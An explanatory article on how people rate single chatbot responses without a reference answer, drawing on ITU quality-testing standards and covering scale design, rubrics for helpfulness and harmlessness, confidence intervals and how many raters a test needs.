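# Human rating of AI outputs without a reference answer

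## What it means to rate an answer without a reference

In absolute category rating (ACR), a rater sees or hears one item by itself and judges its quality by putting it into one of a few labelled categories, usually five, from bad (1) to excellent (5). The mean opinion score (MOS) of an item or system is the average of its ratings. Engineers have long used ACR to test telephone lines and television pictures, and AI developers now ask people to rate chatbot responses in much the same way.

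With a chatbot, an item is one prompt and one response. Suppose a user asked how to persuade an elderly father to stop driving, and the chatbot replied with four paragraphs of advice. The rater reads both and scores the response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. A reference would be a correct answer to check the response against, or a sample of known quality to compare it with. The rater sees neither, so the score depends on their own idea of what makes advice of this kind good.

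### Why open-ended answers lack a reference

Some tasks have an answer key. A Python function, for example, either passes its tests or fails them. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tasks like this, which allow only two labels, from tasks whose outputs can be ranked across many levels of quality, such as writing a one-paragraph summary. Advice about an elderly father's driving is the second kind of task. One good response might script the conversation, and another might suggest a driving assessment by someone outside the family. If a developer picked one of them as the correct answer, raters would mark the other down just for being different.

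The quality of an answer is also partly a matter of taste. Sensible people disagree about how blunt such advice should be, and checking won't settle the disagreement. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expected human feedback to have its largest advantage in these cases, where people can easily judge an answer but can't readily write down the rule behind their judgment.

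Television engineers usually have a reference to rate against, the original recording from before compression or transmission. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets standards for such tests, asks in *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023) for an original of optimum quality, because defects in the reference make the results unstable. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be a response by a skilled human writer. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose conversations with an ideal assistant, then asked crowdworkers to compare their model's responses with the writers'. The crowdworkers preferred the model's responses about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn against reading this as a measure of performance on real tasks, but it does count against using expert writing as a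 reference, because responses that lose more often than they win cannot mark the top of a scale.

### The family of rating methods

Absolute rating is one of several related methods, which differ mainly in what the rater has to compare the item with.

| Method | What the rater sees | What number results |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute category rating (ACR) | One item alone | A category, usually 1 to 5; the average is the MOS |
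| Degradation category rating (DCR), with a visible reference | The reference and the item | A category for how far the item falls short of the reference; the average is the degradation MOS |
| Comparison category rating (CCR), with a visible reference | The reference and the item, in random order | −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better); the average is the comparison MOS |
| ACR with hidden reference (ACR-HR) | One item alone, with the reference somewhere among the other items | The item's rating minus the reference's rating, plus 5; the average is the differential MOS |
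| Paired comparison | Two items together | A choice; many choices give a percentage or a position on a scale |

The hidden reference needs some explanation, because the rater does not know that it is there. As *Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion (VMAF) on 360VR contents* (2019) describes the procedure, the original turns up at a random point in the session, unpaired with any degraded version, and the rater scores it like any other item. The experimenter does the comparing afterwards. Naderi and Cutler (2025), in *Comparative Study of Subjective Video Quality Assessment Test Methods in Crowdsourcing*, give the formula from ITU's video standard:

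difference score = rating of the item − rating of the reference + 5

If a rater gives the original a 4 and the compressed version a 3, the difference score is 3 − 4 + 5 = 4. Adding 5 puts a copy that is as good as its original at the top of the familiar scale. A mediocre original with an equally mediocre copy therefore also produces a 5, even though the rater called both fair. The difference score measures how faithful the copy is, while the plain MOS measures how good the rater thought it was. Only the second measure makes sense for a chatbot, which copies nothing.

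The abbreviation DMOS can confuse readers because papers define it differently. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) uses it for the average rating in a degradation test, where the rater sees the reference, while *Perceptual Visual Quality Assessment* (2025) uses it for an average of differences between two separate ratings.

Paired comparison produces only preferences, so the analyst has to build the rating scale from them. A common tool is Thurstone's model, which treats the perceived quality of each item as a draw from a bell curve. The further apart the centres of two curves are, the more often raters will pick the better item. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* proposes setting the unit so that 75% of raters pick the better of two items one unit apart. The resulting scale shows the order of the items and the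 distances between them, but not whether any of them is good, since raters could produce the same spacing from a set of responses that are all bad.

According to Naderi and Cutler's earlier *A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment* (2022), ITU recommends showing raters a reference when a test concerns the fidelity of a process or when the systems under test are of high quality. Doing so roughly doubles the cost, they write, because it requires longer sessions or larger panels. In their test on compressed video, the two methods that show one item at a time agreed most closely with each other, as did the two that show the reference.

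Three of the five rows in the table do not apply without a reference. A developer who wants people's opinion of open-ended responses can ask them to give an absolute rating or to choose between two responses. The case for choices over ratings rests on separate evidence. When there is only one response to judge, only the absolute rating applies.

### Where the method comes from

The contents of ITU's telephone standard P.80, *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (March 1993), include an annex on listening tests by absolute category rating. In August 1996, ITU replaced P.80 with P.800, a revision with the same title that added comparison category rating and remains in force.

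The ITU issued its older television standard, BT.500, in 1974 and had revised it fifteen times by 2023. It covers rating with a reference, rating without one, and direct comparison.

Both standards were developed for laboratories with controlled equipment. P.808, ITU's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021), moved speech tests online. Participants listen in their own surroundings on their own devices, and ITU presents the results as a complement to laboratory tests. A crowd rater who scores chatbot responses at home works in roughly the same conditions.

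The standard for multimedia is ITU's P.910. ITU's study group on service quality agreed a revised text at its Geneva meeting in June 2026, according to *Executive Summary, SG12, June 2026* (2026). ITU approved the revision on July 29. The new edition, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2026), is in force, but only as a prepublished document that requires an ITU member account to access. Everyone else has to use the October 2023 edition, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023), which ITU lists as superseded but still offers free of charge. Naderi and Cutler's 2025 comparison follows the 2023 edition.

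None of these documents concerns text. ITU's standard for chatbots, P.852, *Subjective quality evaluation of text-based chatbots* (2022), is aimed at customer service. Participants talk to the chatbot to complete a set task, then fill in questionnaires about the whole exchange rather than scoring a single response. In June 2026 ITU registered a project on rating text from language models, *Subjective evaluation of text quality in passive applications* (2026), due in December 2027. It is meant to cover summaries and translations but not chatbots. People who rate single chatbot responses on a five-point scale are therefore using a procedure designed for other material.

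### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Raters in a telephone test judge sound quality, while raters of AI assistants more often judge helpfulness and harmlessness. Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did much to popularize both terms when they proposed in December 2021 that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless.

Askell and colleagues describe a helpful assistant as one that makes a clear, concise attempt to do the task or answer the question. It asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests, such as a plan to build a website in assembly language. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory content, including by subtext. It politely refuses to assist with dangerous acts and takes care when its advice could have serious consequences. Askell and colleagues add that what people consider harmful varies with culture and context, and they concede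 that all their criteria are "at least somewhat subjective". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) restates the definitions and presents them as loose.

Askell and colleagues consider honesty more objective than helpfulness or harmlessness, since much of it depends on whether the assistant's statements are accurate. A checker can often look that up, so honesty often has a reference, which the other two qualities usually lack.

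For raters, helpfulness is how well a response serves what the user asked for or needs, and harmlessness is how well it avoids causing or assisting harm. Researchers often have raters judge harmfulness instead of harmlessness, as Bai and colleagues did in 2022. Some of their crowdworkers asked the model for help with ordinary writing and questions, and at each turn picked the more helpful of two responses. Others tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response.

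Helpfulness and harmlessness overlap. Askell and colleagues grant that the two are the same if withholding a benefit counts as a harm, but they keep separate terms because they find it easier in practice to distinguish active harm from withheld help. The qualities also conflict, most plainly when a user wants help hurting someone else. Bai and colleagues measured this conflict with preference models, which learn to predict which response people will choose. Models trained mainly on judgments of one quality did much worse than chance on the other. A flat refusal to explain bomb-making could fairly earn a 1 for helpfulness and a 5 for harmlessness, and a single overall score of 3 would hide both ratings.

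Developers differ in how much they define the terms that raters apply. For the final evaluations in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI gave its labellers written definitions, under which a helpful output follows the user's intention and helps the user solve the task. It also told them that truth and harmlessness outweigh helpfulness for most tasks. Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers interpret the terms themselves, because they wanted to test a training method and did not want to prescribe what the terms mean. "Helpful" scores from the two projects would therefore not measure the same thing.

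Developers use such judgments to compare and train models. Bai and colleagues compared their models by converting crowdworkers' choices into Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. They also trained a preference model on the choices and used its score as the reward that the assistant learned to maximize. Google trained its dialogue model LaMDA on absolute ratings instead. Human ratings are also used to test automated judges. Media engineers use them to test formulas that predict the mean opinion score, and the 2023 edition of ITU's P.910 has a section on this. Similarly, AI developers have a language model grade responses and then check its grades against people's. If the people's ratings are erratic, even a good automated judge will match them poorly.

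### Reliability and validity

A rating is reliable if the same rater would give it again a week later, and a different panel would give it too. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, so that responses rated highly for helpfulness do help the people who asked.

Absolute category rating has a good record for reliability in the fields where it is traditionally used: speech, images and video. Margaret Pinson, of the US telecommunications agency NTIA, analysed 89 datasets of five-level ratings from these fields and made 88 comparisons between laboratories. She measured, among other things, how often two laboratories rank a pair of items in opposite orders when the items differ significantly. She treats a rate above 0.31% as unusual enough to investigate. The test is lenient because it ignores pairs that don't differ significantly, but such contradictions between laboratories are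 evidently rare.

A rating method can give repeatable results and still disagree with another method on a practical question. Naderi and Cutler ran one comparison test on degraded video twice, and the average ratings for each type and level of degradation correlated at 0.992 between the two runs. Comparison ratings and hidden-reference ratings of the same material correlated at 0.970 when the source videos were good. The researchers then used both methods to estimate the bitrate above which video stops looking better. For high-definition (1080p) video from good sources, the estimate was 8,002 kilobits per second from hidden-reference ratings and 4,916 from comparison ratings. At the lower resolution of 720p, the hidden-reference estimate was the lower of the two, at 2,718 compared with 4,603. Naderi and Cutler conclude that the choice of method should depend on the purpose of the study.

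A rating is called "absolute" when the rater makes no comparison, but a 4 in one test does not necessarily equal a 4 in another. ITU warns that scores from most of its television methods shift with the range of quality in the session, so experimenters should not interpret them in absolute terms.

The validity of ratings is harder to establish for chatbots than for telephones. A caller's opinion of the line is almost exactly what the telephone company wants to know, while a rater's opinion of medical advice is only indirect evidence of whether the advice would help. An entire panel might give a fluent, confident but wrong response a 5, and do the same a week later. Researchers can calculate reliability from the ratings alone, by asking some raters twice or by comparing raters with each other. To establish validity they need other evidence, and the obvious source would be a reference answer.

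## The question and the scale put to the rater

The five standard categories are excellent (5), good (4), fair (3), poor (2) and bad (1). Someone rating the advice about an elderly father's driving reads a question such as "How helpful is this response?" and picks one of these words. The answer depends on how the rater understands both the question and these words.

### Categories and distances

The numbers put the categories in order, but they don't establish that the step from poor to fair is as large as the step from good to excellent. Statisticians call such a scale ordinal. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation. Mapping Evaluation Measures to Interval Scales* (2021), a paper on evaluating search engines, takes the strict view that adding the numbers up has no meaning, because any numbering that keeps the order is acceptable. *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded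 Support* (2018) notes that even two items with the same label need not be equal.

The mean opinion score ignores all this, and a small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose six people rate each of two responses:

- Response A: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3
- Response B: 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5

Suppose six raters score two outputs on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). All six rate output A fair (3), while three rate output B excellent and three rate it bad. Both outputs average 3. If the three low raters had spotted a dangerous error in B, the developer would need to know, but the mean would hide it. Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues argue in *QoE Beyond the MOS* that a mean is not sufficient for many applications. Counting how many raters chose each category requires no additional ratings.

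The tie between A and B also depends on the numbering. If the five categories were numbered 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, the same ratings would give A a mean of 9 and B a mean of 13. If they were numbered 1, 3, 4, 4.5 and 5, A's mean would be 4 and B's would be 3. Many other comparisons have the same winner under any numbering that keeps the categories in order. This is true when, for every category above the lowest, a larger share of raters put one response in that category or a higher one.

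*QoE Modelling, Measurement and Prediction* (2014), a review of research on how users experience networks and services, asserts that analysts cannot apply means and standard deviations to such ratings. It describes a remedy that places the categories on a line from 0 to 1, with the best word at 1, the middle word at 0.5 and the worst at 0. This makes the arithmetic possible but assumes that the categories are evenly spaced, which was in doubt. The review's list of categories is excellent, very good, good, fair and poor. "Good" is the middle category there but the second best on the standard scale, so the word means little unless the reader knows the other categories.

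According to *On the Use of Graphic Scales in Modern Listening Tests*, the literature shows that people often perceive unequal distances between neighbouring labels, especially ITU's quality labels. Yet in three listening tests the participants used the scales almost linearly, possibly because they ignored the words. This gives some support for averaging ratings, but the evidence comes from graphic scales. Listeners using those scales can see the even spacing on a line, while a rater who picks a word from a menu can't.

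Ratings may also shift between languages. For *ODAQ* (2024), a dataset of audio quality, laboratories in the United States and Germany had listeners score the same recordings from 0 to 100. The American scores were generally higher, by about 6 to 12 points on samples deliberately muffled to mark low quality. The researchers suggest that speakers of the two languages may treat the quality labels differently. But for one type of degradation the two laboratories' scores matched almost perfectly, which is hard to explain if the words alone were responsible. Whatever the cause, a developer who collects ratings in several countries would do better to compare chatbots within each country than to compare scores across countries.

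### Points, labels and sliders

A scale with more points lets raters record finer distinctions, if they can make them. ITU's advice on adding points is mixed. Its television standard cites a study of tests without a reference, in which an 11-point numerical scale was clearly more sensitive and stable than graphic and ratio scales. That comparison does not show that 11 points are better than five labelled categories. ITU (2021) discouraged extra levels in its standard P.913. In the 2023 edition of the related standard P.910, ITU lists changes to the labels as acceptable but extra levels as "controversial".

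When many people rate each response, averaging recovers much of the detail that a coarse scale loses. Raters who would like to give 3.5 have to choose 3 or 4, but some will round up and others down. A finer scale helps more when each response has only one or two raters, because there is little to average.

Raters may choose the middle point of a scale because a response is mediocre or because they can't decide. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) includes the form that trained raters at Amazon Web Services used to score 5,364 responses from nine language models. On its question about completeness, the middle option covers both responses with about half the necessary information and cases where the right amount is unclear. On the question about reasoning, the middle option means that the rater can't tell whether the reasoning is correct, so averaging it in as a 3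 treats that uncertainty as medium quality. The question about correctness handles this better, with separate options for too little information to judge and for prompts that have no definite answer. Removing the middle point would force even raters with no opinion to lean one way.

Labels can go on every point of a scale or only at the ends, and the ITU allows either on a continuous line. Labelling only the ends avoids words whose meanings are unevenly spaced, but each rater must work out what the middle means. The benefit may also be modest. *Exploring Stimulus Spacing Bias in MUSHRA Listening Tests* (2025) compared labelled and unlabelled scales with more than 120 listeners and found that the mix of good and bad recordings distorted their use of the scale more than the labels did.

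Descriptions can help raters distinguish the points on a long scale. ITU's 11-point scale for expert viewers starts with "imperceptible" at 10, then splits each of five degrees of impairment in two, depending on whether the defect appears somewhere or everywhere. A defect that is perceptible somewhere gets a 7, and one that is perceptible everywhere gets a 6. The viewer only has to judge how severe the defect is and whether it appears everywhere. A form for rating chatbot responses could similarly separate an error in one paragraph from errors throughout.

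A slider from 0 to 100 removes the need to round, but raters may not be able to judge that precisely. *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* warns that raters may lack a well-calibrated scale of their own for the task. One rater's 63 and another's 70 could express the same opinion. ITU describes a video method that uses such a slider, labelled with the five standard words, and reports that scores vary much more when no reference is available, which is always the case for chatbot raters.

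### The January 2026 grading-scale study

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, directly tested the effect of a scale's range, mostly on text. Earlier research had found that finer scales tended to make human ratings of language more consistent, which gave them reason to expect an effect. Twelve graduate students, six women and six men, each scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The researchers shuffled the items and left about a week or more between sessions with the same material so that raters would not remember their earlier scores.

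Raters could give fractional scores, such as 3.7 out of 5, on all three scales. The study therefore compares numerical ranges and does not test whether five categories are enough.

The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items rather than from raters or noise. The last column is an estimate for a single rater, calculated from the 0–5 result.

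| Benchmark | What people rated | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 | One rater, 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.978 | 0.951 | 0.976 | 0.79 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity of a text | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.942 | 0.63 |
| MoralChoice | Choices in moral dilemmas | 0.949 | 0.947 | 0.948 | 0.61 |
| SummEval | Summaries | 0.930 | 0.943 | 0.963 | 0.53 |
| MT-Bench | Answers to open-ended requests | 0.899 | 0.895 | 0.862 | 0.43 |
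| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of answers | 0.881 | 0.834 | 0.826 | 0.38 |
| All items | | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 | 0.65 |

The range made little difference to how reliable people's ratings were. On 0–100, ratings were slightly less reliable for MT-Bench, the closest of the six benchmarks to ordinary chatbot use, and slightly more reliable for SummEval. With 25 items per benchmark, differences this small are weak grounds for choosing a scale. Li and colleagues favour 0–5 because the students' average scores agreed best with those of six language models on that scale, with an ICC of 0.853 compared with 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. On MT-Bench, agreement was best on 0–10.

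The high figures in the table appear to describe the average of all twelve raters, in which individual quirks largely cancel out. Consistent with this, the six women reached 0.933 and the six men 0.904 on the 0–5 scale, about what one would expect from halving the number of raters. For one person rating MT-Bench answers, the estimate is 0.43, so less than half of the variation in that person's scores would reflect differences between the answers.

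An ICC of 0.899 is therefore good evidence that another twelve similar students would give much the same averages. It does not show that ratings are reliable when a developer has only one person rate each response, or that the averages are valid. TruthfulQA has the lowest figures on every scale, and Li and colleagues describe its questions as hard to score from a single response without more context or a reference.

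### Wording the question

The question on the Amazon form is "How helpful would most users find this Output?" Its seven options run from "Not helpful at all" through "Neutral/Mixed" to "Above and beyond". The second-lowest option is "Very unhelpful", which a rater could reasonably think is worse than "Not helpful at all", since an unhelpful answer may do harm. Because the question is about "most users", raters have to predict other people's opinions. This may reduce the influence of personal taste, but raters have to guess who those users are.

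"Helpful" also means different things to different people. Among responses about the father's driving, a rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative will prefer one that explains how eyesight and reaction times decline with age. A rater who takes it to mean kind will prefer one that acknowledges how painful the conversation will be and suggests a gentle way to open it. A rater who wants something to act on will prefer one that tells the user how to book a driving assessment this week. Spiliopoulou and colleagues define helpfulness as how useful and supportive the output is for most users, which allows all three readings.

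A written rubric tells raters what to look for, so their interpretations of the question vary less. The same form's completeness question defines its five points by how much of the necessary information is present: none, less than half, about half, most, or all. Raters can still disagree about which information is necessary.

The form's results don't show that such descriptions produce more agreement. All three raters chose the same option for 67% of responses on completeness and 68% on helpfulness, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.47 for both. The comparison is loose because the questions differ in subject and number of points, and the raters had training in both. A rubric also replaces the rater's idea of helpfulness with the developer's, which is useful for checking whether a chatbot meets a specification but a drawback for finding out what the public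 thinks of it.

To measure harm, Li and colleagues used a toxicity form that lists factors for raters to consider: hate speech, the targeting of groups, stereotypes, intent to harm or demean, and the severity of the language. The form does not describe the points of the scale, so raters have to decide for themselves whether a politely worded stereotype is worse than a crude insult aimed at nobody.

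Toxicity is also narrower than harmfulness. Polite, accurate instructions for poisoning someone contain no hate speech and could reasonably score 0 on this form. A question about the harmfulness of a chatbot's response needs scale points that refer to consequences. For example, 1 could mean that the response offers no help with causing harm, 3 that it gives general information someone could misuse, and 5 that it gives specific, usable instructions for seriously hurting a person.

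### One score or several

An overall score is quick to collect and makes outputs easy to rank, but each rater has to decide how to weigh different qualities. For MT-Bench answers, Li and colleagues told raters to consider helpfulness, correctness, depth and clarity, without saying how much each should count. Two people could agree that an answer is clear but wrong and still give it different scores.

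Asking separate questions shows where a response falls short, but makes each response more work to rate. The Amazon form has six questions, none about harm, because Spiliopoulou and colleagues had left out potentially harmful prompts. They also analysed HELM Instruct, an earlier dataset in which crowdworkers gave separate ratings from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, harmlessness and three other qualities.

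The case for separate scores is strongest when safety is at stake. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) imagine a depressed user who asks a chatbot for ways to end their life. The researchers rate a reply that supplies methods high on both harm and help, and a flat refusal that cites policy low on both. A third reply declines to give methods, tells the user that they are not alone and points them to a suicide prevention hotline. Saha and colleagues rate it low on harm and high on help.

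On five-point scales, the flat refusal would score 5 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness, like the refusal to explain bomb-making. The reply with methods would score 1 for harmlessness and 5 for helpfulness, which gives the same average. A combined scale could therefore give the same rating to a reply that might contribute to a death and one that is merely cold. A rule that harmlessness comes first would break the tie, but raters would need to know the rule and apply it consistently.

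The first reply deserves its high score for helpfulness only if helpfulness means doing what the user asked. A rater who considers what the user needs would give it a 1, and the tie would disappear. The rubric therefore has to specify which meaning applies when a request conflicts with the user's interests. With separate scores, the developer can decide afterwards how much weight to give each quality, and can change the weights without having the responses rated again.

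## Running the test and computing the mean score

After settling the question and the scale, the developer has to choose prompts, find raters and collect their votes. ITU's television standard, BT.500, describes how to run such a test from start to finish, and most of the steps also apply to chatbot responses. The main difficulty is time, because a rater can watch a typical test clip in ten seconds but may need several minutes to read a long answer.

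### Choosing the prompts

The right material depends on the purpose of the test. For measuring overall performance, ITU recommends scenes that are "critical but not unduly so", meaning hard enough to reveal faults but still something a broadcaster might show. For finding weaknesses, it recommends material that strains one particular attribute. The question about an elderly father's driving would suit a test of overall performance. A prompt engineered to extract bomb-making instructions would suit a test for weaknesses, but a chatbot's average score on such prompts is poor evidence of what ordinary users get.

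The ITU considers difficult test material essential because experimenters can account for its difficulty when they interpret the results, but they can't infer from results on easy material how systems will perform on hard material. For example, two chatbots may write equally good birthday greetings but differ widely in the quality of their advice on a custody dispute.

The minimum numbers of test scenes in BT.500 are too small for testing chatbots. ITU accepts as few as two scenes for faults that look much the same in every picture. When the content affects how a fault looks, it asks for at least four, half of them definitely critical and half moderately critical. A chatbot can do well on four requests and fail on the fifth for unanticipated reasons, so developers need dozens or hundreds of prompts. If they draw these at random from real conversations, the average score estimates quality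 in actual use. Scores on hand-picked hard prompts don't provide that estimate, however many prompts there are, so a developer who uses both kinds should report their scores separately.

### From the instructions to the vote

ITU excludes observers who know the system in detail from helping to develop it. The others learn how the test works, what kinds of fault to expect and how to use the scale. They then practise on items that cover the test's range of quality but use different material of similar difficulty. For a chatbot, these could be a few responses, from poor to excellent, to prompts that don't appear in the test.

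Practice can also expose misunderstandings. Pinson, Janowski and colleagues (2012), in *The Influence of Subjects and Environment on Audiovisual Subjective Tests*, ran the same test of video clips with sound in six laboratories. One participant's ratings correlated at only 0.09 with the panel's averages. An interview revealed that he had been judging the programmes rather than how well the equipment reproduced them. Someone rating a chatbot could similarly score the wisdom of the user's request, or mark down an accurate answer because it contains bad news. Asking raters to explain a couple of practice scores would catch this before the real test.

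The first session starts with about five items to let raters' opinions settle, and later sessions start with about three. The experimenter discards the ratings of these items. The other items follow in a random order, balanced so that tired raters don't always rate the same systems. If the test includes two chatbots' responses to the same prompt, each rater should see them far apart, preferably in different sessions. Otherwise raters use the first response as an informal reference for the second.

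ITU limits a session to half an hour. Pinson and colleagues' test fits easily, since 60 ten-second clips take ten minutes to watch, plus time to vote. A 600-word response takes two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so half an hour is enough for 12. Five of those don't count in the first session and three don't count in each later one, so a rater would need 12 sessions to score 100 responses. Checking facts would add more time. Shortening the responses would change what the test measures, so it is better to give each rater a random share of the responses.

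ITU also suggests repeating some items across sessions to check that raters are consistent. Repeating items works less well with text because people remember striking answers, so Li and colleagues spaced out their sessions.

Rating text also differs from rating video in that raters can always reread an answer, and with a long one a careful rater should. In the 2023 edition of its multimedia standard, P.910, ITU lists an option to watch a clip again among its "controversial" changes to the method. ITU also accepts an option to skip an item in that edition, which would suit a rater who can't tell whether some tax advice is sound.

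### The mean and its confidence interval

ITU requires a 95% confidence interval with every mean. For one response rated by N people, the formulas are:

- mean = sum of the ratings / N
- standard deviation, S = √[sum of (rating − mean)² / (N − 1)]
- 95% confidence interval = mean ± 1.96 × S / √N

Suppose 24 people rate the advice about the father's driving. Seven give it a 5, eight a 4, eight a 3 and one a 2. The mean is 3.875, or about 3.9, and the standard deviation is 0.9. The margin is 1.96 × 0.9 / √24, or about 0.36, so a very large panel of similar people would probably average somewhere between 3.5 and 4.2. Because the formula divides by the square root of N, halving the margin would take four times as many raters, or 96.

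The multiplier 1.96 is right for large panels. With a small panel, the standard deviation is itself an imprecise estimate, so statisticians use a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution. For 24 raters it is 2.07, which widens the margin only to 0.38. For three raters it is 4.30, and with the same standard deviation the margin would be about 2.2 points, making the interval wider than the whole scale.

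An interval of this kind accounts for the chance that other raters would have scored this advice differently. Even a narrow one applies only to this response and doesn't show how the chatbot would answer another prompt.

### Prompts and raters as two sources of error

A score for a whole chatbot depends on which prompts the developer happened to choose as well as on who rated the responses. Suppose that P prompts produce P responses and that each of R raters scores them all. The variance of the overall mean (the square of its standard error) is then:

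variance = (prompt variance / P) + (rater variance / R) + (residual variance / PR)

Prompt variance measures how much response quality varies from prompt to prompt. Rater variance measures how much raters differ in overall strictness. The residual covers the rest, such as one rater's dislike of a particular response or a lapse of attention.

If the standard deviations are 0.8 for prompts, 0.5 for raters and 0.7 for the residual, then with 100 prompts and three raters the variance of the mean score is 0.64/100 + 0.25/3 + 0.49/300, or about 0.091. Its square root is 0.302, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.59. The table shows how the margin changes when the developer collects more ratings or distributes them differently.

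| Design | Ratings | Prompt part | Rater part | Residual part | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 3 raters score everything | 300 | 0.0064 | 0.0833 | 0.0016 | ±0.59 |
| 1,000 prompts, 3 raters score everything | 3,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0833 | 0.0002 | ±0.57 |
| 100 prompts, 30 raters score everything | 3,000 | 0.0064 | 0.0083 | 0.0002 | ±0.24 |
| 100 prompts, 30 raters score 10 responses each | 300 | 0.0064 | 0.0083 | 0.0016 | ±0.25 |

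With three raters, nearly all the error in the mean score comes from the raters, so adding 900 prompts barely reduces it. Thirty raters who score ten responses each give a mean nearly as precise as thirty who score all 100, with a tenth of the work. Dividing up the responses therefore spares raters long sessions with very little loss of precision, provided the developer recruits enough people.

An analyst who treated the 300 ratings in the first row as independent would report a margin of ±0.13, less than a quarter of the correct ±0.59. Even ±0.59 is optimistic, because three people are too few to estimate how much raters in general differ. The developer can leave out the rater part only if the score is meant to represent these three people and no one else, as it might be with permanent staff who check every new version. The margin would then be ±0.18.

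*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found the same problem in significance tests, including on toxicity data. The p-values were higher when the analysis accounted for how each rater behaved across items than when it drew raters afresh for each item. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the systems were equal.) Researchers who account for rater behaviour therefore need more ratings to reach significance.

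Rater variance can also be very small. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), three raters used a set rubric to score code written by language models. The estimated rater variance was 0.0014, compared with 2.80 for the error term. This shows only that the three raters gave nearly the same average score, though the paper interprets it as a high level of consistency among them. Raters with equal averages can still disagree about individual programs. The three may also happen to be equally strict, so the result is weak evidence that a fourth rater would be as strict as they were.

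### Comparing two systems

Developers often care more about whether a chatbot beats the previous version than about its score. If the same raters score both versions, most of the rater error cancels. A strict rater who takes half a point off everything lowers both averages by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change. Using the same prompts for both versions also cancels the effect of prompt difficulty.

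With the illustrative figures above, suppose both versions answer the same 100 prompts. If a separate panel of three raters scores each version, the margin for the difference is 0.81. If one panel of three scores both versions, and strictness and difficulty cancel completely, only the residual contributes to the variance of the difference. That variance is 2 × 0.49/300, and the margin falls to 0.11.

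The cancellation is incomplete in practice because raters differ in taste as well as strictness. Someone who likes short answers will consistently favour the terser version. If such preferences have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the margin with three raters rises from 0.11 to 0.47. More prompts would barely reduce it, since the same three raters' tastes would affect every prompt. A developer who divides the responses among many raters should therefore give each rater both versions' answers to the same prompts, spaced well apart.

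### How many raters a test needs

ITU asks for at least 15 observers in a television test unless the chosen method specifies another number. It allows fewer for exploratory work, which the experimenter should label "informal". For sound, ITU (2019) sets the normal minimum at ten expert listeners or twenty non-experts.

P.913, ITU's standard for internet video, recommends more people: at least 24 in a controlled environment, and 35 in a public one or when the items span a narrow range of quality (Pinson and Janowski, 2014, *A New Subjective Audiovisual & Video Quality Testing Recommendation*). The standard counts the participant's home as a public environment, so 35 is the closest guideline for crowd raters. It may be the right number for chatbots even in a controlled environment, because developers often want to compare two versions that are almost equally good.

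These numbers come largely from the six-laboratory test. Pinson and colleagues repeated it in ten environments, from quiet rooms to a cafeteria, and found that the number of participants mattered more than language, lighting or background noise. The nine-person group's average scores correlated with the other groups' at 0.93 to 0.96. Among the six groups of 24 to 33 people, the correlations were 0.96 to 0.99. The clips ranged from almost uniformly bad to nearly excellent, which makes high correlations easier to achieve. The correlations fell when the researchers kept only clips from a narrower range.

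A correlation between panels doesn't tell a developer whether a gap of half a point is real. Pinson (2020), in *Confidence Intervals for Subjective Tests and Objective Metrics*, addressed this with 433,398 ratings from 60 tests of images, video and speech. For each test she compared every pair of items and looked for the difference in mean score at which 95% of pairs were statistically different. For well-run tests on the five-point scale, the detectable differences were:

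| Raters per item | Detectable difference in mean score |
|---|---|
| 24 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.5 |

The figures for the three smaller panels come from randomly drawing raters out of 16 tests with 24 raters each. Pinson presents all the figures as the best that careful experimenters can expect, and says that an ordinary panel of 24 may detect only differences of 0.5 to 0.7. Differences below about 0.2 are unlikely to show up with any number of raters.

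These limits apply to single items, and pooling many items from one system improves precision. In one speech dataset, eight listeners per recording could reliably distinguish recordings 1.4 points apart. When Pinson pooled 512 ratings for each transmission condition, the detectable difference fell to 0.3 points, a reduction of less than fivefold from 64 times as many ratings.

Pinson also compared the conclusions that different laboratories reached about the same pairs of items. In well-designed tests, both laboratories found the same item better in 63% of pairs on average, and both found no significant difference in 17%. In another 19%, only one laboratory found a significant difference, and this share rose to 26% in tests with a narrow range of quality. The two laboratories very rarely found opposite items better, but a developer who repeats a test can expect some significant differences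 to disappear.

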